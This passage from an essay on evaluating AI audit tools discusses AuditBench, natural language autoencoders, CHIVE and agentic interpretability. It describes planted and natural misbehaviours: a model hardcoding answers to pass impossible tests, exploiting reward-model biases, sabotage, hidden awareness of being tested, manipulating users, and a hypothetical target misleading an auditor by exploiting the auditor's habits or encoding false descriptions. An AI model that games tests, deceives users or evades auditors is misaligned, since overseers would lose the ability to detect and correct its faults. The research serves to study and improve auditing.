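The second explanation is that agents could not tell useful evidence from noise. In one configuration, the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the target. Many of these conversations tested for sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself.

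The summaries did help with some behaviours. Agents that had them identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. They could still have asked the questions that worked for the other agents, but the summaries distracted them. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits more, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those.

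These results give some support to the idea that auditors should record a judgement before they read a tool's summary. An agent could investigate alone, save its list of suspicions and only then open Petri's conversations. AuditBench did not test this order, but researchers could easily do so with its software.

The third explanation is that agents saw the relevant evidence but misinterpreted it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the hidden behaviour. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never set the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

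Another target becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents took it for flattery. They needed to compare the two explanations on a case where they predict different things, a habit that BUGGY's designers recommended to trainee teachers. For example, an agent could have asked ten dull questions in a row about train timetables. A flattering model would have had little to praise, while a model with the planted behaviour would still have become more enthusiastic.

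The researchers identified these causes by looking at what agents did, and did not measure how many failures each one explains. Their tests of the tools may also exaggerate the gap, because a judge who knows the answer can recognise clues too faint for any auditor to reasonably interpret. The test in which an AI model guessed the behaviour from the tool's output avoids this problem and is the fairer comparison.

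Human auditors have similar difficulties. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a human team audited a set of models that included harmless ones. The team misjudged most of the models and struggled to trust correct evidence from a model's activations.

### Ten guesses and no harmless models

The 58% success rate in AuditBench is the share of audits in which at least one of the agent's ten guesses was right, not the share of guesses that were right. In 100 audits with the best tool, the agent would submit 1,000 guesses. If each successful list contained one correct guess, about 58 of the 1,000 would be correct. A company that received such a list would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was true.

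Ten guesses also make luck more important. Suppose an agent submits the same ten common faults for every model without examining the models. If the list covers three of the 14 behaviours, the agent will succeed on 21% of the models. AuditBench's comparisons between tools are more reliable than its absolute scores, because the agent had ten guesses in every configuration. Even so, the ten-guess rule may favour tools that suggest many different ideas over tools that point clearly to one. Developers should also publish how often the first guess is right and how well a fixed list of guesses would score.

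Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an agent never has to conclude that a model is harmless. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game that did include harmless models. A person and an AI agent worked together on five models, identified all three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the other two. This game is a better measure of whether auditors can be trusted, although it had only five models and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

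The answer key can also omit real faults. The training error that Sheshadri and colleagues corrected had caused some models to continue past the end of a reply and invent the user's response. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked. An agent that reported this fault would have been right but would have earned no credit, because nobody had planted it.

The opposite problem is a planted behaviour that hardly ever appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more often than the untrained model. Even so, organisers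 should run a similarly strict check before they blame an auditor for finding nothing.

### Whether findings about human learners apply to AI auditors

The methods that tutoring researchers used to measure learning can be applied to both human and AI auditors, because they do not depend on how a human mind works. A developer can compare audits with and without a tool, use targets the auditor has not seen, count false alarms and check answers against a key. Some of this is easier with AI agents, because researchers can start 16 runs from the same point, whereas a human auditor who has tried one tool on a model brings that experience to the next audit.

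However, the large number of runs can make the results look more precise than they are. Each AuditBench configuration has 896 runs but covers only 14 behaviours, so a tool that happens to suit three or four of them could raise the average noticeably. The researchers also tuned the tools on 12 models that covered six of the behaviours, so the tools may have an advantage on those six.

Explanations that involve memory and motivation are much less likely to carry over from students to agents. A student may avoid hints out of pride or click through them to finish early. An agent may ignore a tool for quite different reasons, such as having seen few examples of it in training. The remedies may differ too. Messages about seeking help did not raise students' geometry scores, but a clearer instruction might be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Spacing out practice to prevent forgetting is pointless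 for an agent that starts every audit with no memory of the last.

Anthropic found that some of its AI agents' failures resembled those of human auditors, but the agents also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in ways a person would not. It warns that this limits what researchers can learn from agents about which tools would help people.

A format that suits people may also be wrong for agents. Standard data-analysis tools often produce charts, which an agent may struggle to read. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes an automated search for statistical models whose outputs a language model can predict from their written form. Four data-science agents scored 8% to 73% higher on a set of analysis tasks with these models than with standard tools. A developer who expects both people and AI agents to use an audit tool should therefore test it separately with each.

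### Scoring the auditor and the tool together

The main design rule from AuditBench is to compare an auditor's score when using the tool with the same auditor's score when working alone. Karvonen and colleagues also measure tools this way. A tool's accuracy on its own cannot replace this comparison, because a tool can display the answer and still leave the auditor no better informed.

The comparison should cover several kinds of target model, including harmless ones, and report results for each behaviour. An average would hide that Petri's summaries helped agents find one behaviour but led them to miss another. An organisation might do better to run one audit with the summaries and a separate one without them than to give everything to a single agent. It should compare this pair with two audits that use the same tools, since a second audit may help regardless of its tools.

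When a tool gives little uplift, the developer also needs to know why. Suppose auditors find the planted behaviour in 35 of 100 audits alone and 38 of 100 with a new tool. The tool produced strong evidence in 80 audits, but auditors opened it in only 30 of those and named the right behaviour in 20 of the 30. Making the tool more accurate could help in at most the 20 audits where it produced no strong evidence. The larger problem is the 50 audits where auditors never opened the evidence, so the developer should first change how the tool presents its results. If auditors had opened the evidence in all 80 audits but named the behaviour in only 20, they would need more help forming and testing hypotheses.

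This rule could lead developers to abandon a good tool because today's auditors use it badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how developers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. Tests without an auditor also need far fewer resources, and the AuditBench team needed them to choose between many versions of each tool. Developers should keep using such tests to decide which tools are worth improving, and repeat the full comparison whenever a new kind of auditor becomes available. But an organisation choosing a tool for an audit next month needs to know whether its current auditors will find more with it.

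## Natural language autoencoders and the counterfactual prediction test

In 2026 researchers tested a new audit tool, the natural language autoencoder, on a planted behaviour and on behaviours that had arisen in ordinary training. It helped auditors find the planted behaviour, but neither it nor two older tools helped an AI agent predict the others. The difference matters because most real audits look for faults that nobody planted.

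### How the autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations at one token into a few short paragraphs of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives an auditor a list of labelled features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from copies of the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the target's activations at a token, without the text that produced them, and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.

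The researchers train the two copies together, so the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and the reconstructor learns to use them better. The idea is that a description must contain information about the activations if another model can rebuild them from it.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

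A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, the mean is (0, 0), the activations are (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (3, 2). The activations' squared distance from the mean is 25 and the reconstruction's squared error is 4, so the score is 1 − 4/25, or 0.84. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

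The formula doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser began its training by imitating these guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. The reconstructor therefore relied mostly on the meaning of the words, but this does not show that the descriptions were true.

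### What the autoencoder added to audits

Anthropic tried the autoencoder on the auditing game that Marks and colleagues designed, in which a version of Claude secretly exploits the biases of reward models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents that had the autoencoder but not the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

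In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned reward-model biases. This is an advance because earlier successes in this game had depended heavily on training data.

At least 85% of the audits still failed, however, even though the researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had already located the concept of reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer could not have used the earlier work to choose a layer.

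Anthropic has also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and in one case replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

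The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so. They showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. No one can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, which should reduce suspicion, and altered the model's activations to raise or lower it. The signs of suspicion in the descriptions generally rose or fell as expected.

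These checks support comparisons between tests, but not the exact figure of 26%. The researchers counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness of a test. If they had sampled 100 tokens, the figure would probably have been higher.

Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. An auditor can catch that mistake by reading the couplet, but can't catch a false statement about the model's reasoning that way. In the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

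### High reconstruction scores from false text

False descriptions should make reconstruction harder, so training might be expected to weed them out. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way, starting from descriptions that were Claude's best guesses. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false. For example, Claude described an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles as tracing the craft to Portuguese fishing villages.

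| Starting descriptions | FVE before reconstruction training | FVE after | Plausible statements before | Plausible statements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false text eventually scored almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's statements became less truthful as its score improved.

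The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions can still help the reconstructor. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. False statements can also work as a code. If the verbaliser regularly wrote "Portuguese" about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn what the word stood for, but an auditor would be misled. Translating the description into French would not expose the code, because the false statement would survive the translation.

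Training did remove useless text. In another run, every starting description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and the verbaliser dropped that sentence within 100 training steps. The score therefore penalises irrelevant statements far more effectively than false ones.

The experiment used one small model, so it does not show that Anthropic's larger autoencoders are equally unreliable. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 wrote much more plausible text than either Qwen autoencoder, yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. A developer can use the score to track training progress, but it is not evidence that the descriptions are true. Checking that requires a test from outside the system, as it does for the LISP tutor's estimates of mastery.

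A partial remedy is to reward accuracy directly. In an experiment on another Qwen model, the verbaliser was also rewarded for names and numbers that appeared in the original passage. The share of its names and numbers found in the passage rose from 12% to 42%, and the reconstruction score stayed almost the same. But this reward cannot correct a claim about the model's reasoning, because the passage contains nothing to compare it with.

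### CHIVE: finding behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test interpretability tools on natural behaviours, which have no answer key, so they built CHIVE, a system that creates one by experiment. It runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, and the system measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. An AI judge reviews the experiments and discards poorly supported explanations. Each investigation costs about $2 in Claude fees.

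The mistake about the random-number function came from one of these investigations. A user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1 and then adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the result is a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

| Change to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
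|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | about 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | about 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | about 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what "max" and "min" do | about 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | about 43% |

The error was just as common without the rest of the script. Changing either name nearly eliminated the error, while another pair of names that suggested limits preserved much of it. Gemma apparently treated "max" and "min" as the limits of the range even when it had done the arithmetic correctly.

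CHIVE turns such results into claims for a prediction test. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, a claim counts as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was 15 or less. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" changed the error rate by 83 points, so a claim about that edit would be true. The comment changed it by 14 points, so a claim about the comment would be false. Asking for bugs changed it by 44 points, so a claim about that edit would be excluded.

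The false claims are not obviously false, because Claude had thought each edit worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or based on several changes at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### A predictor with and without tools

An AI agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. The predictor could not edit the prompt or change the target's activations.

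Each score below is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
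| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the predictor could use a tool ten times instead of five. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles, and his three co-authors had all worked on natural language autoencoders. They had little reason to hope for a negative result about their own tools, which makes the one they published more credible.

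### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and the type of claim, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot, and the predictor correctly concluded that the added statement would make no difference.

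In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. It had copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. It had been leaning towards the right answer when it saw only the conversation.

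The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked for explicit causal statements in the natural language autoencoder's output on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. They found one for only three claims, or 0.6%. Searching every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

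Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing. At least one appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Most repeated what the predictor could already work out from the conversation.

The overall scores also combine two opposite changes. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. The tool made Claude more likely to dismiss a real cause. An auditor with the same tendency would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

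### Disagreements about the null result

One objection is that the test excluded intervention, the most useful thing an auditor can do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme, then used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activations. Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", although it found a clean new rhyme only about half the time. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such methods because a predictor that could intervene could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their finding therefore applies to tools that only read activations.

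Karvonen and colleagues argue that hypotheses are easy to get, in reply to the possible defence that the tools are also useful if they only suggest hypotheses and don't choose between them. They gave two older versions of Claude descriptions of four puzzling behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. One version had the most trouble with the language-switching case, where its first guess was the published cause in only three attempts.

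This reply is persuasive for a behaviour that somebody has already noticed and described, but less so for finding a new one. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes, and may have included details that an auditor would not have thought important. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for odd tool outputs is a separate and useful job.

Planted behaviours may also be easier for the tools to detect. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. In the randomNum case, the parameter names were part of the prompt, so an auditor would not have found it strange to see them among the active concepts.

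The hardest disagreement is about questions without known answers. Answering CHIVE's questions doesn't require an interpretability tool, because anyone who can prompt Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens. Auditors most need such tools for questions like whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for its reliability on questions without them.

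I think this is right about causal claims, but it may be too pessimistic about other uses. The tools in CHIVE often identified the relevant ideas, so they may help an auditor check whether a model's activations represent the idea of a test. They rarely showed whether such an idea changed the model's behaviour.

### Results that depend on how a behaviour was planted

AuditBench showed that a tool's success can depend on how researchers planted a behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool detected the quirk were therefore unlikely to come from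 how often it appeared.

Most methods added the quirk after ordinary training had finished, as is usual in auditing games. A more realistic method mixed it into one of the original training stages, which often made it harder to detect with the tools. Detection was much harder when the researchers taught the quirk to a new model by training it on the replies of a model that already had it.

The training method that was easiest for the tools varied with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. These models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies audit have. Still, a tool's score on one set of planted behaviours is a poor guide to its score on another, so developers should vary the training method as well as the behaviour.

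### How much auditors rely on these tools now

Anthropic is investing more in tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work likely to bring benefits within 18 months. This is partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their replies and written reasoning may reveal less. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models now rely on methods that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence.

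An outside review also suggests that such evidence cannot yet settle much. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

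The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication, though it did neither. They assessed the company's whole argument, so their doubts are not specifically about natural language autoencoders. But as models become more capable, METR will be less able to draw reassurance from their limited capabilities, and the argument will have to rely more on evidence about what the models are trying to do.

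### Leads and confirmed findings

Developers should test audit tools on both natural and planted behaviours and publish the scores separately. Planted behaviours are useful because a developer cannot count on finding a natural example of a secret loyalty. A tool that does well only on planted behaviours might be reasonable for checking whether someone has tampered with a model, but its score would be poor evidence that it can explain faults that arise in ordinary training.

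An audit tool should also mark each of its outputs as a lead until the auditor has confirmed it by another method. Suppose a description suggests that a customer-service model refuses refunds because it thinks a customer is lying. The auditor deletes a sentence in which the customer changes the date of purchase, and refusals fall from 24 of 30 replies to 3. Changing the customer's name instead leaves 23 refusals. The auditor has now confirmed that the sentence causes most of the refusals. The claim that the model thinks the customer is lying is still a lead, because the model may be refusing because the new date puts the purchase outside the refund period.

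Agreement between two tools is weaker confirmation if both read the same activations. Searching the training data, as Anthropic did in the language-switching case, is a more independent check. Some leads, including many about whether a model suspects it is being tested, may never be confirmed, and auditors should list the checks they tried in the audit report. They should not treat the absence of a lead as evidence that a model is safe, since the autoencoder in CHIVE made real causes easier to miss.

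Checking every lead could take more time than an audit allows. If a tool produces 200 leads, an organisation could check 40 of them at random. If six prove correct, about 30 of the 200 are probably correct, and the organisation can decide whether finding the rest is worth the effort. Recording this rate across audits would give the developer a measure of the tool's accuracy on real models, where no answer key exists.

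Auditors may stop noticing a label that appears on almost everything. Organisers could test this by adding false descriptions to a tool's output in an auditing game, showing the labels to half the auditors, and counting how many false descriptions each group reports as findings.

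## AI models that teach people about themselves

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), propose that a model should explain itself in a conversation that it adapts to the listener. They compare such a model to a teacher who judges a lesson by what the student has understood. A natural language autoencoder, by contrast, describes a model's activations without adapting to the reader, and it cannot help an auditor who misunderstands the description.

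### How agentic interpretability would work

The proposal has three parts. The model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying a point the user didn't ask about. The explanation develops over many turns. The model also keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to say next. It may simply remember that the user has never studied gravitational waves, or it may keep an organised record of everything the user has grasped or confused. Meanwhile, the user comes to understand the model more accurately.

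Most of this corresponds to a tutoring system.

| Tutoring system | Agentic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Problems to practise on | New inputs for which the user predicts the model's response |
| Student model | The model's picture of the user |
| Rules for choosing when and how to help | The model's own decisions about what to explain next |
| Expert knowledge of the subject | The model's knowledge of itself |

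The last row is the weak point because the designers of an algebra tutor know algebra, whereas models, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, have little understanding of why they do well at some times and badly at others. A model that handles long documents poorly may be unable to identify this weakness. Kim and colleagues hope that a user's questions about hypothetical inputs will help both the user and the model work out why its performance varies.

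GUIDON had difficulty turning MYCIN's reasoning into a lesson, even though its record of that reasoning was accurate. A language model teaching people about itself can easily adapt the lesson to its listener, but the lesson may be wrong. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model's fluent account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer.

### How to test whether the user has learned

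Researchers cannot directly measure a user's understanding of a model, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the user can predict the model's behavior on new cases. In one example, a user learns from a conversation that a model judges flowery replies more favorably. The user then judges new replies, and the researchers compare these judgements with the model's. If researchers cannot obtain the model's answers, they can instead measure success on an end task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

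Some users will want to improve the model rather than learn from it. For them, the proposed test is whether their changes make the model work better. An auditor needs the prediction test more, because someone can improve a model by trial and error without learning what was wrong with it.

Conversations are harder to evaluate than fixed explanations because each user's questions change what the model says next. Two auditors may receive quite different explanations, which makes results hard to reproduce. A developer could partly address this by randomly assigning 50 auditors to question a model about itself and another 50 to spend the same time trying inputs on it, then comparing how accurately each group predicts the model's behavior. This would show whether conversation helps more on average, but not which explanations made the difference.

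### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of these conversations. The nearest real experiment is a chess study that Kim also worked on. It used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

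AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring ways the game might continue. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rated lower. They defined a concept as a direction in the activations, v, that satisfies this condition at each step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in the other one. In an invented example, z⁺ is (4, 1, 2) and z⁻ is (1, 1, 3). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 4 for the preferred continuation and 1 for the other, so the first number may represent something that made the plan attractive. The researchers reversed the condition for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also favoured directions with few non-zero entries, to keep irrelevant information out of each concept.

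This method produced many concepts that were either familiar or useful in only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. First, they checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on positions illustrating the concept helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

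The researchers then tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without a label or description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

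| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king so much that White could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying AlphaZero's moves and two of four afterwards.

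### What four grandmasters can show

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging because players at this level have little left to learn from other people. But the study had no control group. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, a comparison the researchers had already used for the student network. Some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the second test, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The players may also have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they cannot rule it out, and they call the study a proof of concept.

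The results for individual concepts are also uncertain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more of them would have been rises about 5% of the time.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so this was a prediction test. But AlphaZero's move was usually the best one, so a grandmaster could have found it by playing better chess without understanding AlphaZero any better. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by using cases where their model was often wrong, but such cases are hard to find when the model plays better than everyone taking the test. An auditor looking for faults can find them more easily, because a faulty model's response often differs from the right answer.

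The study did not test conversation. AlphaZero did not model the grandmasters or adapt its lessons to them. Schut and colleagues suggest that a later version could let players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies.

Developers of audit tools could still borrow the first filter. Before recruiting auditors, they could check whether a tool's explanations help another AI model predict the target on new inputs, and compare them with explanations of something irrelevant. This would be an easy way to discard useless explanations. Those that passed would still need testing on people, because the grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13 concepts that the student network had learned.

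### A target model that studies its auditor

Agentic interpretability relies on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable if a model tries to deceive its users, and they recommend examining the model's internals directly for high-stakes work such as audits for hidden goals.

The method is both attractive and dangerous because a teacher who knows what a student misunderstands can correct the mistake or exploit it. Suppose a target model learns in conversation that an auditor always checks quotations and never runs experiments. It could then give an explanation full of accurate quotations but with a false central claim that only an experiment would disprove.

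Models can learn to treat people differently depending on how easily those people can be manipulated. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models that learned this from training on users' approval. In one setup, a model learned that users who preferred red could be manipulated and users who preferred blue could not. In another, the model could tell the two kinds of user apart only by talking to them. It still learned harmful behaviour easily, but it often misjudged which kind a user was.

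A model's assumptions about its user can also distort an audit even without deliberate deception. *Social Priors* (2026) tested how models responded to requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. When the prompt included five exploitative requests from the same user, the rate of attributing bad intent rose by nine percentage points in an ordinary model and by 26 to 29 points in three specially trained versions. An auditor who has just asked a series of suspicious questions may therefore see behaviour that other users would not.

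### Questioning a model while changing its activations

In reply to the objection about deception, Kim and colleagues imagine "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while switching off connections or strengthening activations inside it, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with whatever the intervention revealed. They add that even ordinary questioning gives a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself if it goes on long enough.

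Honest AI models could best teach people about themselves if they could reliably describe what was happening inside them. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, reports that Claude models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have added to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

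Models may also be unable to tell where a disturbance comes from. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used prompts to push four open models towards a concept without directly altering their activations. The models often reported that someone had altered their activations, even though their instructions explained the difference.

A false answer during an intervention is weak evidence of deception. Suppose honest models contradict the internal evidence in 40% of interventions and deceptive models do so in 60%. An auditor who gave a model a 10% chance of being deceptive should raise that estimate to only about 14% after one contradiction.

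A model might also notice that its activations have been edited and change its answers. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report concepts added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of additions involving concepts it had not seen in training, compared with 7.9% before training. But detection did not help the models resist steering. When steered towards particular wrong answers, the best model gave those answers 34.8% of the time after training, up from 21.2% before. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained model incoherent, while the trained model gave a fluent wrong answer.

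Auditors may learn more by intervening on a model than by interviewing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which researchers shifted models' activations towards a pattern associated with being evaluated. The models then mentioned evaluation more often, though the size of the effect varied between models. The researchers found this by comparing what the models wrote with and without the change, so they did not need the models to explain it.

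There is less evidence that long questioning will expose a liar. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to recognise other models' lies. When tested on lies unlike those in their training, these detectors did barely better than models that had only been given instructions. Skilled questioners might do better, but it isn't safe to assume they will.

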